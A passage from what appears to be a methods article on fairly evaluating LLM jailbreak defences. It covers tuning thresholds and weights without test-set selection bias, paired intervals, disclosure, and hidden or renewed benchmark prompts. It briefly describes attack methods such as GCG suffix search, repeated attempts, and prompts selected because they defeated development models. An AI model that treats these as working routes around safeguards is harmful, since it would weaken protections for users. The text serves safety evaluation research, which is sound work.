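With 200 harmless prompts and the threshold at the tenth-highest score, a new harmless prompt from the same source has a 10 ÷ 201 chance of reaching the threshold, or about 5%. That is an average over many possible samples. The true false-alarm rate for any one sample has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a filter meant to block 5% of harmless prompts could easily block 3% or 7%. With 2,000 harmless prompts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points. Harmless prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones, so this precision takes little extra effort.

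The greater danger is an unsuitable collection of harmless prompts. A threshold that blocks 5% of ordinary requests may block far more of the harmless but alarming-sounding ones in XSTest. The choice of harmless prompts also mattered for a weight edit that Han and Takahashi tested. When they computed the edit's direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones from the over-refusal and general-ability benchmarks, the edit lowered one fine-tuned model's over-refusal score by 4.8 points. When they took the harmless prompts from Alpaca instead, the score rose by 1.2 points.

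Harmless prompts alone usually cannot determine several settings at once. Many combinations of a threshold and a weight will give a 5% false alarm rate, and some will catch far more harmful requests than others. A designer could instead choose the weight through cross-fitting and set the threshold for each weight from harmless prompts.

### Which procedure to use

The limits in this table are rough. They assume harmful-response rates of around 5% to 20% and prompts that are mostly distinct.

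| Defence | Harmful prompts available | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with one threshold | Any number | Threshold from harmless prompts at a stated false-alarm rate |
| Several settings, no training on the prompts | Fewer than 100 | A default fixed beforehand, or tuning on a different benchmark |
| Several settings, no training on the prompts | 100 to 1,000 | Cross-fitting, with the bootstrap as a check |
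| Several settings, no training on the prompts | More than 1,000 | A fixed split |
| Trains on the prompts, cheap to retrain | A few hundred | Nested cross-validation, or the bootstrap with labels from cross-validation |
| Trains on the prompts, expensive to retrain | Several hundred or more | One split into training, tuning and reporting parts |
| Revised by hand after reading failures | 100 or more | A fixed split with an unread reporting part, or a different benchmark |

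None of the options in the table works well for a designer who has 40 harmful prompts and a defence that must train on them. Nested cross-validation is possible, but it would give a very imprecise result. Writing or borrowing more prompts would help more than any way of splitting the 40.

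## What papers should report and benchmarks should supply

A sound way of choosing a threshold or weight helps readers only if the paper describes it and uses it for the rival defences too. Most of the necessary details are easy to report, because the designer already has them. Benchmark makers can do more, since they decide which prompts designers see and how often designers may test on the rest.

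### Tuning every defence equally

In a fair comparison, the new defence and every rival have the same search budget, the same tuning prompts and the same rule for choosing a configuration. Tuning only one of them on the test prompts can reverse a ranking, as the Delft averages showed for 18 of 35 neighbouring pairs.

A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look like an improvement even when nobody tunes on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison in which an ordinary model beat several specialised methods after researchers tuned just three of its training settings on a validation split. They suggest that some published gains come from more thorough tuning rather than better methods.

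In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tuned every method they compared. Their defences train a model to treat a disguised harmful request as it would treat the plain one. One, BCT, trains the model to repeat the response it gave to the plain request. Another, ACT, trains the model's internal activations to match those for the plain request. They tried a range of learning rates for these and for two standard training methods. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights.

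They chose the learning rates on HarmBench and on OR-Bench, a set for measuring over-refusal. They reported results on four other sets, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest for jailbreaks and XSTest and WildJailbreak for harmless requests. This kept selection bias out of the reported scores. However, the training data also came from HarmBench. If the same requests were used for both training and tuning, the search may have favoured learning rates that fitted those requests too closely. That could lead to a worse choice of learning rate, but it would not inflate the scores on the other sets.

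The tuning was also slightly unequal. ACT has a second setting, the weight of its training objective, which Irpan and colleagues set to 0.0001 because that value did well across model sizes. They left the corresponding weight for BCT at 1. Any advantage from this went to ACT, which still stopped far fewer jailbreaks than BCT.

Giving every defence the same number of configurations can still be unfair if the search ranges differ. Suppose two defences both work best with a merging weight near 0.8, and each gets ten tries. If one search covers 0.1 to 1.0 and the other covers 0.05 to 0.5, the second search misses the best weight, as may have happened with RESTA. When the best value tested lies at the edge of the range, the designer should extend the range.

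The same number of tries is also less likely to find a good configuration when a defence has more settings. Suppose a quarter of each setting's range works well, and a configuration is good only if every setting falls within that quarter. With one setting, 20 random tries will include a good configuration 99.7% of the time. With four settings, only one configuration in 256 is good, and 20 tries will find one about 7.5% of the time. Starting from the values recommended in the rival's original paper reduces this disadvantage.

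Jailbreak tests should also equalise the number of attempts an attacker gets. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition alone by sending plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model. They counted a request as successful if any attempt drew a harmful response. The success rate was 58% with five attempts per request and 98% with 80. They therefore fixed the number of attempts within each group of attacks and used the same numbers when testing defences.

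Luo and Han's rules do not separate tuning from testing. They use one set of 100 harmful requests for their jailbreak tests, so the reported results seem to come from the same requests used to help select combinations of defences.

Small technical choices need to match as well. In *Position*, the conference version of their paper on unreliable safety evaluations, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on Llama-3.1 with several reasonable set-ups. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as conversation formatting and the numerical precision of the weights. A designer who copies a rival's score from another paper could mistake such a difference for an effect of the defence.

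### What a paper should disclose

A paper that proposes or compares defences should report:

- which prompts informed which choice, including choices of judge, wording and saved model, and whether anyone read the responses
- how many configurations the researchers tried for each defence, over what ranges, counting abandoned versions and random seeds
- the rule for trading safety against over-refusal, and whether they fixed it before the search
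- results across the whole range of each important setting
- a paired interval for the difference between the new defence and each rival.

The trade-off rule matters because it can determine the result. Irpan and colleagues chose the configuration with the highest harmonic mean of two shares, the harmful requests that the model resisted and the harmless requests that it answered:

score = 2 × resisted × answered ÷ (resisted + answered)

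A defence that resists 95% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones scores 0.838, as does one that resists 80% and answers 88%. If defences had to answer at least 85% of harmless requests, only the second would qualify.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the extra refusals to their selection rule, because some other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal. They plotted every run in an appendix, so readers with different priorities can look for a better compromise.

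Results across the whole range also help when one defence blocks more attacks but the other answers more harmless requests. Averaged over the test sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time with BCT, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests. With ACT, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. These two results cannot show which method is safer at the same level of over-refusal. When comparing attacks, Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate. Designers of defences can similarly fix over-refusal and compare harmful-response rates.

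Such comparisons need enough harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues had 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so the 95% interval for BCT's 75.5% ran from 66.5% to 83.8%. Beyer and colleagues point to a larger set, CoCoNot, with 1,306 prompts similar to those in XSTest. Testing on it takes little compute because each prompt needs only one response and no attack.

A paired interval uses the fact that both defences faced the same prompts. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the new defence fails, c the number on which only the rival fails, and n the total. The standard error of the difference in their rates is

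√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose the new defence fails on 36 of 400 prompts and the rival on 48, a gap of 3 points, much like the one between SafeMERGE and RESTA on DirectHarm. If both fail on the same 28 prompts, the new defence alone fails on 8 (b) and the rival alone on 20 (c). The standard error is then 1.3 points, and the 95% interval is 0.4 to 5.6 points in favour of the new defence. Treating the two scores as independent would give an interval of −1.2 to 7.2 points, which includes zero, so the paper would have to call the result inconclusive.

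This interval is valid only if the designer chose both configurations without using these prompts. After test-tuning, it is centred on an inflated difference. It also does not account for the judge's mistakes. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses, and the gap between the attack success rates measured with each judge varied by up to 24 percentage points across models. They recommend checking about 100 responses by hand to confirm that the judge still works for a new defence.

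A short statement can cover most of the list:

> We chose all settings using HarmBench's 80 text validation behaviours and 500 harmless Alpaca prompts. We tried 20 configurations each of our defence and four rivals, over the ranges in Appendix A. For each defence, we kept the configuration with the lowest harmful-response rate among those with at most 5% over-refusal. We scored only those five configurations, once each, on DirectHarm and XSTest, and read no responses to either beforehand. Appendix B gives all 100 tuning results and paired 95% intervals.

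Designers who tuned on the reported prompts should say so in the same place. Readers can roughly estimate the bias from the number of configurations tried, and a cross-fitted rate would give them a better estimate.

### Objections to stricter evaluation

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own recommendations. Larger sets of prompts take a lot of compute when every prompt needs its own attack. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request, runs the model about 256,000 times per prompt with its usual settings. Small sets let university groups test ideas quickly, and are enough when an effect is large. If a defence cuts the harmful-response rate from 60% to 10% on 50 prompts, even an unpaired 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 34 to 66 percentage points.

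This is a good argument for small experiments, but it does not justify a ranking based on a three-point gap. It also does not apply to disclosure, because reporting the number of configurations requires no extra runs.

Another objection is that machine learning has advanced despite flawed benchmarks. Researchers criticised the standard measures of image generation for years while the images improved rapidly. A field can progress despite many wrong comparisons because later work corrects them. A company choosing between two filters today can't rely on later corrections, so it would benefit from knowing how each paper chose its threshold.

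Beyer and colleagues doubt that good advice will spread on its own. They want conferences to write requirements into their reviewing guidelines and reviewers to reject papers that don't meet them. They say the requirements should fit each field, because reviewers and authors ignore general rules that make no sense for their work. A requirement that every defence paper report its tuning prompts and number of configurations would be specific enough for a reviewer to check in a minute.

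### Development prompts

Benchmark makers can make good practice easier by publishing a small development set with the benchmark. Beyer and colleagues propose one for quick experiments but would still require the full benchmark for a paper's main claims. They warn that reviewers might come to accept results on the small set alone, which would fragment the evidence further. They want the benchmark's documentation to state which claims each part can support.

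Their proposal is mainly meant to save computing time. It can also prevent selection bias only if the main score excludes the development prompts. The development set also needs harmless prompts, because a designer who has only harmful ones must find another way to set the limit on over-refusal.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, uses development prompts to build its own jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark compares each model's unsafe-response rate before and after attacks. Across eight models, the average rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how they prepared each attack:

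1. They listed the configurations in the attack's original documentation.
2. They applied these to about 15 development prompts, roughly one for each category of harm.
3. They sent the resulting prompts to three models, and people and language models judged the responses.
4. They kept the configurations with the highest success rates and left the development prompts out of the 264 requests used for scoring.

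Fifteen prompts are few for choosing an attack configuration. With three models, they give 45 responses per configuration, so a success rate of 50% has a standard error of at least 7.5 percentage points. A poor configuration would make the attack weaker than it could be, but the choice of prompts would not bias the scores. Fifteen prompts would be far too few for tuning a defence, because a defence with a true harmful-response rate of 9% would fail on only one or two of them.

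MLCommons also bars testing of any model used to help create or tune the attacks, because the attacks would work better against that model than against others and make it look less safe. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been used to help write the prompts for one of the 11 scored attacks, was mistakenly included among the eight tested models under a slightly different name.

Maple and colleagues kept the result and calculated the largest effect the error could have. If the 11 attacks have equal weight and a model's overall rate is R%, removing one attack can lower that rate by at most (100 − R) ÷ 10 points, or 7 points when R = 30%. They report that the change would not affect the model's grade.

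That limit covers only the attack that Qwen helped to write. Qwen was also one of the three models used to compare configurations, so it may have influenced the choice of settings for other attacks. For the next version, MLCommons plans to check every candidate against a list of the models used in construction, matching them by weights rather than by name.

### Hidden prompts

Designers can still tune on the scored prompts if they are public, even when the instructions forbid it. MLCommons therefore divides its AILuminate safety benchmark, which has more than 24,000 prompts per language, into a public Practice set of about 12,000 and a private Official set. Designers can tune freely on the Practice prompts, and MLCommons can measure the result on prompts they have not seen. Hiding the Official prompts also stops designers from reading individual failures and writing a fix for each one.

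The jailbreak benchmark takes its 264 requests from the Practice set, so a designer may already have tuned on the plain requests, and only the attacked versions are secret. Maple and colleagues plan to draw the requests from the Official set in future.

Keeping test prompts secret limits which systems can be tested. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights, partly because sending the prompts to another company's servers would have meant losing control of them. The results therefore leave out many widely used commercial systems. When prompts are hidden, designers must also rely on the benchmark's makers to run their defence, which can be slow or expensive.

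Readers also have to trust the results more, because they cannot check for ambiguous prompts or wrong labels. MLCommons publishes its scoring rules and its judge's measured error rate, which is still above its target, but shares the prompts and responses only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attacks, which is useful but less independent than an outside review.

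Hidden prompts also become outdated. Some attacks in the MLCommons set are several years old, and newer models may resist them because developers have trained against similar ones. Every published score also reveals a little about the hidden set.

### Renewed prompts

Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new held-out prompts regularly, for example every quarter. A defence designed before a release cannot have been tuned on those prompts. However, a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so benchmark makers should run the same few unchanged models on both to measure the difference.

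Jailbreak Distillation is a way to produce new sets with little manual work. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, followed these steps:

1. They took HarmBench's 200 standard requests.
2. They used existing attacks on four small development models to produce many disguised versions of each request.
3. They tested these versions on the development models and selected prompts that succeeded against many of them.
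4. They used the selected prompts, unchanged, to test 13 other models.

The separation in the last two steps prevents another form of selection bias. When a prompt is chosen because it defeated a particular model, its results on that model overstate how often similar prompts would succeed. Scores for models not used to choose the prompts do not have this bias, although some of the 13 were newer or larger versions of the development models and may share their weaknesses.

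Choosing the most successful prompts gave an average attack success rate of 81.8% on ten of the other models, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool. But the 95% intervals separated only 32 of the 45 pairs of models with the most successful prompts, compared with 39 with the random ones. Choosing the best prompt for each request in turn was a reasonable compromise, with a success rate of 73.3% and 38 pairs separated.

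Rerunning the procedure with new attacks changes how the 200 requests are disguised but not the requests themselves. A defence tuned on HarmBench would still be tested on topics it was tuned on, so fully renewing the test also requires new requests.

### Limiting what repeated submissions reveal

If designers can submit defences to a hidden set as often as they like, they can tune on the returned scores. Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a method for limiting this, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, would work like this on a safety benchmark:

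1. The organiser divides the prompts into a public and a hidden part, and sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget.
2. A designer submits a configuration, and the organiser measures its harmful-response rate on both parts.
3. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added to the comparison, the organiser returns the public rate. The designer could already have measured that, so the answer reveals very little about the hidden prompts.
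4. If they differ by more, the organiser returns the hidden rate with random noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser stops answering.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a limit on how much any single prompt can affect the answers. With n hidden prompts, a budget B and a noise level σ, the paper proves a limit of

ε = 2B ÷ (σn)

If a designer uses the answers to choose a configuration, that configuration's average rate on the hidden prompts will be at least e^(−ε) times its average true rate, so a smaller ε means better protection.

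With 400 hidden prompts, a budget of ten and noise of one percentage point, ε is 5. A defence with a true rate of 9% could have an average hidden rate as low as 0.06%, so the guarantee is worthless. Guaranteeing an average of at least 8% would take about 17,000 hidden prompts, or 1,700 with a budget of one. These figures allow for the worst possible designer, and ordinary tuning would distort the hidden rate much less.

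A few hundred prompts are also too few for the threshold to work well. With 200 public prompts, 200 hidden prompts and a true rate of 9%, the difference between the two measured rates would have a standard error of 2.9 points. The organiser would need a threshold of about 6 points to avoid wasting the budget on chance differences. Test-tuning usually inflates a score by less than that, so the algorithm would often return the inflated public rate.

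The reusable holdout is also limited in how many misleading results it can handle. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), this number grows only with the square of the holdout's size, which does not give an exact limit for 400 prompts.

The Ladder is simpler and needs no public prompts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed it for competitions such as those on Kaggle. It shows a new score only when the new entry is clearly better than the designer's previous best:

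1. The organiser chooses a step size and measures the first submission on the hidden prompts.
2. The organiser shows its harmful-response rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. For each later submission, the organiser checks whether the rate is lower than the last one shown by more than the step.
4. If it is, the organiser shows the new rate, again rounded. Otherwise the designer sees the old rate once more.

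With a step of 2 points, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Rate on the hidden prompts | Rate shown to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | 14% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 14% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 12% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 10% |

The designer never learns that the second and fourth versions did slightly better, so there is no small, possibly lucky gain to build on.

Blum and Hardt prove that after t submissions, with n prompts and a step η, the chance that the displayed rate differs from the best true rate so far by more than a + η is at most

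exp(−2a²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

For 20 submissions and 400 prompts, the formula guarantees an error below about 42 points with 95% confidence, even at the best step size. Lowering that bound to 5 points would take about 240,000 prompts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required number of prompts also grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

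As with Thresholdout, the guarantee holds even for designers who try to exploit every answer. A practical version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. In the example of 20 equally safe configurations with a true rate of 9%, tested on 400 prompts with a correlation of 0.8, the final displayed rate would average about 8.1%, compared with 7.8% from reporting the best score. The Ladder therefore removes only about a quarter of the bias from an ordinary search of this size.

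Blum and Hardt tested the practical version on much larger sets. In an artificial attack on 4,000 hidden labels, this version kept the bias small, while Kaggle's usual system showed strongly misleading scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo competition with 3,600 public test examples, it gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle. They note that the statistical test behind the step works poorly when error rates are close to zero, as they often are for good defences.

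A cap on submissions protects a small benchmark better than either algorithm. If each designer tunes on development prompts and may test only three configurations on 400 hidden prompts, the best of three equally safe configurations will look about 0.5 points too good when their results have a correlation of 0.8. With only one submission, there is no selection bias.
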